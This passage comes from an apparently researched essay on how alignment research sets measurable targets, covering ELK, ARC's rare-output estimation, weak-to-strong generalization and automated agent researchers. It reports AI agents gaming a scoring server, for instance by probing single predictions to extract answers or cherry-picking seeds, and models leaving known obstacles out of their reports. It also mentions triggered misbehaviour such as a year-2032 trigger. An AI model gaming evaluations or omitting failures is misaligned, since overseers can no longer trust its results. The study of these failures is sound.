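2. The breaker supposes that the model and the people who label its training data both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The model's network contains different variables from the human one.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce, which converts the values in the model's network into values in the human one.
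4. The breaker describes another, which takes only the video and the actions from the model and then reasons as a person would. It fits the training data equally well and misses any tampering that would fool a person.

The builder can object that no real model reasons so neatly. Christiano and colleagues answer that a method should still work on a model that does, and they expect messier models to be harder to handle.

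The builder then tries better training data. One person operates the vault and tries to fool the others, and the reporter learns from the operator's answers. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copied the observer would now score worse. The breaker responds with a reporter that checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter scores as well as an honest one in training but misses an attack based on physics that no person knows.

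Christiano and colleagues wanted the game to end with either a method that nobody could break on paper, ready for testing in practice, or a case that defeated every method and made them doubt that a solution exists. They hoped for significant progress toward one of these by the end of 2022. Any counterexample rules out a method, but whether a method passes depends on how hard and how well people search for one. The approach lets researchers consider many ideas quickly, but it may overlook methods that exploit the structure of realistic models, as the Alignment Research Center acknowledges.

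Newcomers can have trouble connecting this work to experiments. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) reports that ELK made sense as philosophy but that it was hard to think of concrete experiments to run on current models.

### From latent knowledge to rare outputs

By 2024, ARC had dropped most of the approaches in the 2021 report and was publishing work on several subjects whose connection was hard to see. Hilton (2024), in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, drew the connections as a diagram with four levels of detail:

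1. The overall goal is to design AI systems that try to do what their operators want, using methods that keep working as systems become more capable.
2. Two problems stand in the way. One is ELK. The other is *alignment robustness*, which means that a system stays aligned when it meets inputs unlike those in its training.
3. ARC hopes to make progress on both with *heuristic explanations*, mathematical accounts of why a network behaves as it does. Computers would find and use them automatically. They would be less strict than proofs, and people might not be able to understand them.
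4. Such explanations have two main uses. *Low probability estimation* means working out how often a model would produce some rare output. *Mechanism distinction* means noticing that a model reached its answer in an abnormal way, for instance because someone has tampered with the camera.

Low probability estimation mainly supports robustness, while mechanism distinction is the route to ELK. Perfectly estimating the probability of rare outputs would not by itself produce an honest reporter, so progress on low probability estimation, the subproblem ARC went on to measure, is only indirect progress on its 2021 question.

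An arrow in the diagram means that solving one problem should help to solve another. Hilton says that in some places all the subproblems need to be solved and in others any one is enough, but he doesn't label which arrows are which. Readers can therefore see how solving a subproblem would help with the problems above it more easily than they can see which of those problems a failure would block.

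### One output in a billion

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests would almost never trigger the bad behavior. If researchers could estimate its probability over a very broad range of inputs, they might notice that it was above zero, and could then train the model to lower the estimate.

Random sampling is impractical for detecting very rare failures. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. A service that handles a billion requests a day would produce one catastrophe a day on average, but a tester who tried a million random inputs would have a 99.9% chance of seeing none. The tester would expect the same result from a model that never fails, and could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three in a million, which is 3,000 times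 the true rate. The tester would need about three billion inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and about 100 billion to measure the rate to within roughly 10%.

A better method has to account for events that haven't been observed. It could search for inputs that cause them, but this isn't always feasible. For example, SHA-256, a standard scrambling function in cryptography, turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output chosen in advance. But we can still estimate that output's probability by treating the bits as random, which gives 1 in 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>−77</sup>. ARC wants to find similar arguments for neural networks.

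### The 2024 experiment

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned this into a scored test. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. The event to predict was the model choosing a particular token next.

For each model and kind of input, they ran about 4.3 billion random samples to estimate the true probabilities, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. These estimates are rough for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion token turns up only about four times in that many samples. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

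Wu and Hilton compared two families of methods. *Importance sampling* searches for inputs that produce the token, samples similar inputs more often, and then weights the samples to correct for this. If an input becomes 1,000 times as common, each occurrence counts one-thousandth as much.

*Activation extrapolation* works without finding any such input. Its main version, which comes closest to ARC's idea of a heuristic explanation, records the model's final activations and splits each into two parts. It combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose, to simplify, that a token appears only when two independent conditions hold, each with a probability of about one in 31,600. Each condition occurs about twice in the real samples, so about four of the 4.3 billion artificial samples contain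 both, which gives the correct probability, one in a billion. If the conditions tend to occur together, the estimate will be too low.

To score an estimate *q* of a true probability *p*, Wu and Hilton used

loss = *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability, so very rare tokens count as much as less rare ones. It is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. Penalizing underestimates more heavily is sensible for a safety test, although they chose the formula for other reasons. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so before scoring they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens.

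They developed the methods on four kinds of input and finalized them before trying the other four. The results were similar on both halves. Both importance sampling methods beat the main extrapolation method, which beat a simpler version that was barely better than always giving the same best guess. The importance sampling method that treats each input token separately did better on smaller models, and the one that allows for interactions between tokens did better on larger ones.

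ARC's preferred kind of method had performed worse than importance sampling, but Wu and Hilton remained interested in it for two reasons. First, training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behavior and train on them, so it offers little that is new. Second, any search for such inputs would fail on a model that computed something like SHA-256.

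This explanation for the bad score follows from a rule that ARC published three years earlier, so it deserves less suspicion than such explanations usually do. Under that rule, one plausible case where a method fails is enough to reject it, even if it does better on average on small models. The rule counts equally against the extrapolation method, which would also fail on a model whose two parts are not independent. Wu and Hilton offered that method only as an early proof of concept. They also conceded that single tokens are an unrealistic target, since a developer could filter out a bad one. The behaviors that worry people involve long chains of output and action.

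Outsiders could check the score as well as the methods. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that the adjustment step needs true probabilities, which nobody would have in real use because the method is supposed to find them. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. When the two errors are weighted about equally, their own method, which also works on activations, beats ARC's extrapolation on two of the three models and roughly ties on the third. When underestimates are penalized far more heavily, ARC's method can win because it tends to overestimate. A team therefore has to decide which error is worse before it can say which method is better. ARC's written goal suggests that underestimates are worse for a test meant to catch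 catastrophes.

### Competing with sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center restated the problem in *Competing with sampling*, which begins with a "catastrophe detector", a slow but careful AI system that labels another model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Developers would search for inputs that make catastrophes likely while training the model to make catastrophes rare. To do this, they would need a fast estimate of how often the detector labels an output catastrophic.

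An explanation could greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Catastrophes then have a probability of 10<sup>−18</sup>, and sampling would need about 10<sup>18</sup> inputs to find one. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them. ARC estimates that this takes about three million samples, which is optimistic because a million samples for each condition gives only a 25% chance of seeing all three. Thirty million would be enough for a rough estimate.

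ARC now judges its methods by the *matching sampling principle*. For any type of network, there should be an estimator that predicts the network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on *N* random inputs and averaging the results, and that takes no longer. The estimator may use an explanation about as long as the network's own description. It must also be *mechanistic*, meaning that it works from the network's structure and never assumes that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic."

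The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closed it by requiring the estimator to answer questions picked at random after the explanation is written. ARC was attacking a proposal as in the 2021 game, but this time the proposal was its own criterion for progress.

The principle gave ARC a standard for deciding whether its methods were good enough. ARC says it had no particular benchmark for this before 2025. The 2024 loss could rank methods but did not show when one had succeeded. Two other changes are harder to trace to the written goal.

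One is the measure of error. The principle uses squared error, which Wu and Hilton had rejected because mistakes about tiny probabilities barely affect it. For an event with probability *p*, the average squared error of *N* samples is about *p*/*N*. If *p* is one in a billion and *N* is one million, that is 10<sup>−15</sup>. An estimator that always outputs zero has a squared error of *p*<sup>2</sup>, or 10<sup>−18</sup>, which is 1,000 times smaller, even though it never examines the model. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes a similar point with a lock that opens on a single combination.

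The trick stops working when *N* exceeds a billion, and the principle covers every value of *N*, so "zero" would not fully satisfy the principle. But at that point the estimator may use as much computing time as the sampling it was supposed to replace. ARC needs an estimator that does far better than sampling on trained networks, and it expects this to follow once an estimator can match sampling everywhere. The theory of impact depends on this expectation, which the pass mark does not test.

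The other change is in the networks. In 2025, ARC reported an algorithm that competes with sampling on networks with random weights, along with a sketch of a proof. A random network has learned nothing, so the explanation can be empty. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called finding explanations the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. Random networks are a reasonable place to start, but success on them doesn't reduce that risk. ARC had also made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

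| Period | What ARC tries to do | What counts as success | What success would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Design a training method for honest reports | Nobody can find a plausible counterexample | Whether the method works in practice |
| 2024 | Estimate how often small language models choose a rare token | A lower loss than other methods | How low is low enough, and behavior longer than one token |
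| 2025–26 | Estimate the average output of a network, so far mostly random ones | No more error than sampling for the same computation | Whether anyone can find explanations for trained networks |

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) is one researcher's account of the agenda. ARC plans to watch a network during training, record each piece of structure as it forms, and pass it to the estimator. The researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step, that good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". This is the closest thing to a criterion for giving up, but it has no deadline. ARC has also opened a public contest to improve its estimates, again on random networks.

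Detecting abnormal mechanisms, the part of the 2024 diagram that led to ELK, is now optional and mostly on hold. According to the same account, nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise conjecture. The problem it was meant to solve remains. A model smarter than the catastrophe detector could fool it, much as the vault's system could fool the people watching the camera, and *Competing with sampling* mostly sets this difficulty aside. ARC's idea for addressing it is that every fact the model learns in training would also go into the estimator's explanation, so that the model could not exploit knowledge the estimator lacks. That idea depends on the same step that has no worked example.

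### Where critics found the weak link

In the comments under Hilton's diagram, Dmitry Vaintrob, who did not work at ARC, wrote that he thought the research useful but saw little evidence that heuristic explanations belonged at the root of the diagram. He wrote that Stephen Wolfram could draw a similar diagram with cellular automata (simple grid-based programs) at the root and all of physics above them. That diagram would show what would follow if the idea worked, but would give no reason to think it does. Vaintrob wanted the research tied more closely to real networks, for example through a guess about which independence assumption would account for the texture of a cat's fur in an image model.

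Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC began working on heuristic explanations. He defended the general claim that explanations should be mathematical, was less committed to basing them on independence, and conceded that ARC had put too much effort into a still narrower version. He also said ARC should look for concrete cases to test its intuitions, so that it would soon either drop them or have something to convince others with. The matching sampling principle is such a case, but no published account links it to Vaintrob, and Hilton said ARC was already looking for such cases to some extent.

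David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, gave a more detailed criticism in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). He reports that many of the key questions had never been written down. He had volunteered to write them up but kept putting it off because he could not describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, who had the fullest view of it.

Matolcsi's greatest worry is about what ARC calls empirical regularities. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and no deeper reason exists inside the network. An automatic search for explanations has to accept this as a brute fact without also accepting "the model behaves well when we ask it to" as one, because deception could be the reason for the good behavior. Matolcsi saw no workable way to separate the two cases, and noticed that other hard questions kept being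 postponed until someone solved this one.

A related problem is where to direct the search. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects them. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its budget rediscovering gravity and never reach the part of the model that produces deceptive plans. According to Matolcsi, people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success. His own estimate was much lower, though he thought the attempt might produce useful techniques.

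ARC introduced his three posts in a short notice on its site, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, and recommended them to readers who want the details of its plan and the objections to it. In 2025, an ARC researcher conceded in the comments that no realistic use of the method can avoid empirical regularities, because any model that raises alignment problems will have learned from real data. The same researcher said one of the most serious objections to estimating rare outputs is that small estimates could get "lost in the noise".

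A longer reply followed in 2026, evidently from Christiano, who had by then returned to ARC as executive director. He wrote that ARC no longer accepts unexplained facts about a purely computational system. ARC should be able to work out from a chess program's structure how much losing a queen hurts the program's chances, more accurately than by playing out games. One explanation, about as large as the network, should serve for typical questions about it, and the estimator would handle unimportant details by computing for longer. ARC would then not need to decide in advance which behaviors deserve an explanation. Unexplained facts would remain only in data from the outside world, where ARC would prefer the simplest ones that account for the model's performance. It would prefer "Obama follows Barack" to "This model always behaves well," which is about as complicated as the model itself.

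Christiano called the new answers bolder and more falsifiable, which seems right, because if ARC cannot explain a chess program, it can no longer say that some facts about chess have no explanation. But he also said the changes move the difficulty to earlier steps of the plan, and handling real data is still not ARC's main focus. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge.

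Vaintrob, an outsider, needed only the diagram and ARC's published papers to see that the whole plan depended on the lowest node. The diagram was less helpful for judging how weak that node was. Hilton had listed both of Matolcsi's main problems below it, among seven "further subproblems", but gave each only two or three sentences and didn't indicate that one of them might make the plan fail. Matolcsi could judge this better after 15 months at ARC, and reported that the hardest discussions kept ending at the same unsolved question.

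## Weak-to-strong generalization and AI agents that raise its score

For questions that people cannot check, ARC gave up on a score and argued about worst cases. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI built a score for a closely related problem. They asked whether weak supervisors can draw out the full ability of a model much stronger than themselves.

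The weak supervisors they had in mind are people. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, which works as long as the raters can tell good behavior from bad. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, nobody will be able to judge reliably whether the code is safe or does what the user wanted. Burns and colleagues hoped that such a model would already be able to make that judgment, so its supervisors would only have to get it to use that ability.

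An appendix sets out their theory of impact. Developers would use weak-to-strong methods, along with other methods, to align the first AI model able to do alignment research. They would test that model as well as they could, then have it work out how to align much smarter models. The appendix also lists the plan's assumptions, for instance that freshly pretrained models have no long-term goals of their own, with a warning that these may be false.

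### A small model in place of the human teacher

Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, so a small language model stood in for the human and a large one for the superhuman AI. For each task, Burns and colleagues trained three models:

1. The *weak supervisor* is a small model trained on correct answers. It then labels new examples and makes some mistakes.
2. The *student* is a large model trained on those labels, mistakes included.
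3. The *ceiling* is the same large model trained on correct answers. Its score represents everything the model can do on the task.

The metric is *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of the questions correctly, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%. The student has gained 12 points out of a possible 20, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 12/20, or 60%. A student that copies its supervisor exactly has a PGR of zero. Even a PGR of 100% would leave this student wrong on one question in five. A lower ceiling would raise the PGR without any improvement in the student. With a ceiling of 74%, the same student would have a PGR of 12/14, or 86%.

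The models came from the GPT-4 family and covered a ten-million-fold range of training compute. Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, even though they were trained to copy the supervisors' labels. On 22 language datasets, plain training on the weak labels recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than half with the largest students. On chess puzzles, the PGR ranged from near zero to above 40%, and was highest when the two models were close in size. On the third task, which came from OpenAI's own alignment work and involved predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the PGR was usually about 10%.

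Some simple changes helped, but none helped in every setting. One was a *confidence loss*, an extra training term that rewards the student for giving confident answers even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, but that researchers could now make measurable progress on the problem.

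### What the stated differences should rule out

The paper also explains why the experiment may be easier than the real problem. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could easily become the human simulator that worried ARC. The large models in the experiment, by contrast, were surprisingly bad at imitating small ones, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.

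To test how much this mattered, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt stating the weak model's answer. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and with the confidence loss it fell from about 80% to about 5%. This is an extreme test, because a real model would have to predict its supervisor's answer instead of reading it. But it shows that the high scores depended on the weak model being hard to imitate. A PGR of 80% in the usual experiment therefore does not imply that the same method would recover 80% of a superhuman model's ability.

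The large models had also probably seen people discuss similar tasks in their pretraining text. A superhuman model might acquire its most important knowledge in other ways, and that knowledge could be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues conjectured that this difference inflates the results of prompting more than those of training, because prompts work especially well on things a model has seen in text. A team that accepts this warning should be suspicious of any method whose gains come mostly from prompting the strong model well. Text seen in pretraining doesn't explain the whole effect, though, because the PGR was still around 50% in a test with image models that had never seen category labels.

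Methods that need correct answers don't count either, since nobody will have correct answers for superhuman work. On the language tasks, the researchers could raise the PGR by about 15 points by stopping the student's training when it scored best against correct answers. They used this to study the problem but did not count it as a valid method. While developing their other methods, they repeatedly compared their results with correct answers, so they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that development work.

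A team also cannot choose a supervisor for convenience. If the errors in the weak labels are random, a student with enough data can learn the true pattern, because random errors contain no pattern to copy. But people tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly, so their errors do contain a pattern that a student could copy.

The 2023 statement therefore excluded at least two easy ways of raising the score, but it did not change the metric. In the usual experiment, a method that would fail on a skilled imitator can get the same PGR as one that would still work. Burns and colleagues listed several checks for later work, including having third-grade children supervise the strongest models, and optimizing a second model against the student's judgements to see whether those judgements hold up.

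Later papers have followed the warnings unevenly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds on the student's errors and attributes the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. Both are parts of the experiment rather than differences between it and the real problem, although the paper's advice against training for too long does address the copying of errors. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) uses "weak-to-strong generalization" for a weaker learner that improves with imperfect supervision from a stronger source, with the aim of saving data. That reverses the 2023 experiment, which was meant to study how people could supervise something smarter than themselves.

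### Nine agents and a score of 97%

The 2023 plan was to develop weak-to-strong methods first and then use them to align an automated researcher. In April 2026 Anthropic reported doing this in the opposite order. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on raising the PGR. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both this paper and the 2023 study.

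The agents thought of methods, trained models and shared their findings on a forum. They sent their predictions to a server, which returned the PGR. The task was again to predict which chat answers people prefer. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong model had four billion.

Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they worked for 800 hours in total and could invent methods, while the researchers were tuning existing ones. These advantages are unlikely to account for the 74-point difference.

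The agents also found ways to raise the score that none of the researchers had predicted.

| What the agents did | Why it raised the score | Why it does not answer the target question |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most common answer to each math problem | The most common answer is often correct | It needs no weak supervisor |
| Grouped programs by the model that wrote them | Some models write more correct programs than others | It exploits how the researchers built the dataset |
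| Wrote and ran tests on the programs | The tests show which programs work | It bypasses both the supervisor and the student |
| Repeated training with many random seeds and built on the best run | Some runs score higher by luck | Picking the best run requires correct answers |
| Changed one prediction at a time and watched the PGR | The change in PGR reveals the correct answer | It copies the answers from the server |

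To illustrate the last trick, suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points. Changing one prediction moves accuracy by 0.1 points and the PGR by 0.5 points, up if the new prediction is correct and down if it is wrong. The agents used this to check their answers to the five questions they were least sure about. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

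All five tricks raise the PGR just as a real discovery would. A good engineer would run a program to see whether it works. Doing so counts as cheating here only because the target question is what a weak supervisor can draw out of a strong model, and running the program involves neither. Because the agents kept solving the math and coding tasks without any supervision, Wen and colleagues stopped using those tasks for optimization and used them only to test whether methods found on the chat task would transfer.

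The best method transferred to both tasks, while another transferred to math but failed on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it gained half a point, which is within the noise. Burns and colleagues had recommended looking for this kind of practical benefit, and wrote that if their findings never helped with current models, that would suggest they were on the wrong track. One failed attempt is much weaker evidence than a consistent lack of benefit would be, and Wen and colleagues suspect the problem was the way they asked Sonnet 4 for its preferences.

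The method that failed on Sonnet 4 had scored 78% on the chat task. It puts each question to the untrained strong model in several differently worded prompts, estimates where the weak supervisor is unreliable, and relies on the prompted answers there. The 2023 paper expected methods close to this one to look better in the laboratory than they would be later. The method failed in production because the prompted answers were not decisive enough to correct the labels. This fits the paper's expectation but doesn't confirm it, since the production data may just have been harder. The team had taken some precautions against misleading laboratory results, choosing data that a model could not solve from memory and including a highly optimized prompt among its baselines.

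Another of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 93%, follows the 2023 advice more closely. It rewards the student for giving the same verdict when the two chat answers swap places. Burns and colleagues had suggested consistency as a property researchers could check without knowing the correct answers.

The team followed the rule about correct answers less closely. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the search depended on correct answers even when the resulting method did not. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, the data on which researchers tune a method. Nobody could run such a server for a superhuman model, because computing the PGR requires the ceiling. A score of 97% in the usual experiment also gives no evidence about a student that can easily imitate its supervisor.

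### Ten failures that already had benchmarks

Most alignment problems have several competing measures or none. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner picked ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including deception, jailbreaks, reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for what the user wants) and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model with two to seven billion parameters.

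The researchers defined each failure as a specific behavior and chose three to five benchmarks for it. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but not the test questions, and did not know that there was another, hidden benchmark. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 60% of the gap on three benchmarks and none on a fourth would score zero, although its ordinary average is 45%. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions.

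Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method. The system then froze the paper so that "a finding cannot be rationalized after the fact", and a second model checked the description against the code. The paper covered only the method; people had already fixed the target and the metric.

The best methods closed 26% of the distance for sycophancy, 96% for reward hacking, and amounts in between for the other failures. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. Most of the improvement carried over to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior and to models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimized a single benchmark, the result did not generalize.

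The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people tried, including jailbreaks (67% to 10%) and sycophancy (26% to 12%). On three of the seven, no human idea that passed the ability checks scored above zero.

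But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random noise moved each score by about five points, the highest score would typically be about 13 points too high. The geometric mean also makes revision more valuable, because neglecting one benchmark can cancel out good scores on the rest. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labor, not as a direct comparison. In that division, people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

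Cheating was rarer than in the April study. A monitor caught it in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those the agent had only resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Claude models also did the checking, so the count leaves out any cheating they missed.

The study's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described the judge of each fix as "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". The later version, which has "well-characterized" in its title, refers instead to benchmarks specified in advance. The later wording is more accurate, because fallible humans chose the benchmarks and wrote the definitions.

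The definition of deception covers a model "stating something it privately knows to be false when pressured". Like the MASK benchmark, it leaves out an agent that keeps quiet about a failure, so a method could close the whole gap without making the agent any more forthcoming. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to the system card quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

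### Judging research that has no score

Chen and colleagues note that the agents have "nothing to hill-climb against" for failures without a benchmark. Someone would have to judge their work by reading it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that this could lead people to believe a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if the research agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Research on tasks that are hard to supervise will contain undetected errors, and agents that share training data and methods will tend to make the same ones.

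Suppose a company's case for safety fails only if five separate studies are all wrong, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance of failure is one in 100,000 if the errors are independent, but 10% if the same agent did all five studies and would make the same mistake in each.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well people and models can judge research before anyone carries it out. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, each in response to a question that might motivate a project. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, with four assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

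Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, close to chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% overall afterwards and reached 68% only for judgements the researcher made with strong confidence. The final benchmark keeps only the clearest cases, 92 pairs where a confident researcher saw a difference of at least two points on a five-point scale. Estimated agreement on these pairs is 77%.

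The judges also spent only 90 minutes on each batch of 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. More time might well have raised agreement, but a funder with hundreds of applications may not be able to spend much longer on each.

Models did worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the scores are poor evidence about which model has the best judgement.

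One of the models' mistakes was giving too much weight to a proposal's motivating question. Like the researchers, they had been told not to focus on how well the proposal answered it. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs of proposals written for the same question rose by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs. A proposal can fit its stated question very well and still be a poor project. A reviewer who checks only that the metric matches the target will miss this, and it seems a model will too.

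### What cheap optimization does to a written target

When people needed weeks to raise a score, they had a fair chance of noticing from the model's mistakes that the score no longer measured what it should. Agents that try 150 methods in two days remove most of that check on the metric. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at the organization Arcadia Impact, reports that each run produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled code changes, and that researchers who read through them often came away with mistaken impressions. It also found that the metrics the agents optimized often failed to capture the intent of the task.

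This can go wrong even if the research agent doesn't cheat. If it had to raise the invented coding agent's report accuracy, it could succeed by training the coding agent to fail less often, even if the coding agent also became less candid. A human team might have produced the same result, but over several months, with more chances to ask whether it was still working on honesty.

Now that optimization takes little effort, a team can use many metrics and keep some hidden, which may make the choice of metric less important. The August study partly supports this, since several benchmarks together worked where a single one did not. But a hidden benchmark mainly detects methods that overfit the visible ones. If all the benchmarks use a definition that leaves out omissions, another benchmark with the same definition won't detect omissions either.

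The written target is useful only if someone uses it to reject results. Wen and colleagues could do this because their question was specific. If they had written "improve the supervision of strong models", they would have had no reason to exclude running tests on the programs. They conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas and running experiments to designing evaluations. If so, an hour spent on the target question is worth more than it used to be, because it determines what hundreds of hours of automated work will be about.

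Cheap optimization also affects which problems receive attention. An agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Problems without a score still need human researchers, who often disagree about what is worth doing. A company that follows visible progress will therefore work more and more on failures that already have benchmarks. Writing down a target question that nobody can yet measure records what the benchmarks omit, though it doesn't solve this problem.

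The agents could usefully work on the problems raised in the 2023 warnings. For example, they could try to raise the PGR when the prompt includes the supervisor's answer, a setting in which the 2023 methods failed. An agent would probably soon discover that it can delete the sentence containing the answer, which restores the easier version of the experiment. Someone would have to refer to the target question to explain why that doesn't count.

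## Impact questionnaires filled in when a paper is submitted

Most of the researchers discussed so far wrote down their goals voluntarily. Others may need prompting, and attaching a form to each paper is an easy way to do that. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, then at Berkeley and the University of Illinois, proposed such a form for AI safety papers, called an *x-risk sheet* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). They complained that although much safety research aims to reduce these risks, the literature lacked a grounded discussion of them.

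### The 15 items

Authors answer seven of the items in their own words and the other eight by ticking a box or leaving it empty.

| Item | What the authors have to answer (shortened) | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How should the work reduce existential risk from advanced AI? | Text |
| 2 | Which hazards or failures does it affect directly? | Text |
| 3 | Which contributing factors does it affect indirectly? | Text |
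| 4 | In what future scenario could it prevent a sudden, large loss of life, or otherwise do great good? | Text |
| 5 | Do the findings rest on strong assumptions, lack tests on leading models or tasks, or depend heavily on tuning? | Box |
| 6 | Is it implausible that any practical system could ever greatly outperform people at the task? | Box |
| 7 | Does the approach depend strongly on handcrafted features, expert supervision or human reliability? | Box |
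| 8 | Does it trade off strongly against general capabilities or economic value? | Box |
| 9 | How does it improve safety more than general capabilities? | Text |
| 10 | How might it speed up capabilities or existential risks? | Text |
| 11 | Does it advance tasks that ordinary capabilities research already works on? | Box |
| 12 | Does it help research on general abilities such as prediction, reasoning or planning? | Box |
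| 13 | In people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill? | Box |
| 14 | Does it advance safety along with, or by way of, other capabilities? | Box |
| 15 | What other clarifications or uncertainties are worth mentioning? | Text |

The answers to the first four items make up a theory of impact. Items 5 to 8 are about whether the work is likely to influence advanced AI, and a tick usually counts against it. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika expect competition to push out any safety method that makes a model much less useful, unless firm regulations require it.

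Items 9 to 14 come from an argument about metrics. A more capable model often scores better on a safety metric too, so a higher score may only show that the model is more capable overall. In the invented coding agent example, the better coder had higher report accuracy but was no more candid. Hendrycks and Mazeika see the same problem with truthfulness, so they advise safety researchers to work on honesty and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). A team that considered items 11 to 14 before choosing a metric would have had a good reason to reject report accuracy.

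They also recommend measuring a method's effects on both safety and capabilities. Suppose that among ordinary image models, each extra point of accuracy comes with 1.5 extra points on a test of detecting unusual inputs. A method that adds 4 points of accuracy and 6 points of detection then improves safety no more than the accuracy gain alone would predict. A method that adds 3 points of detection and no accuracy gains less on the safety metric, but it does improve safety relative to capabilities. (Later work measured how closely many safety benchmarks follow general capabilities.) However, the sheet doesn't require these measurements, and authors can answer item 9 with an argument alone.

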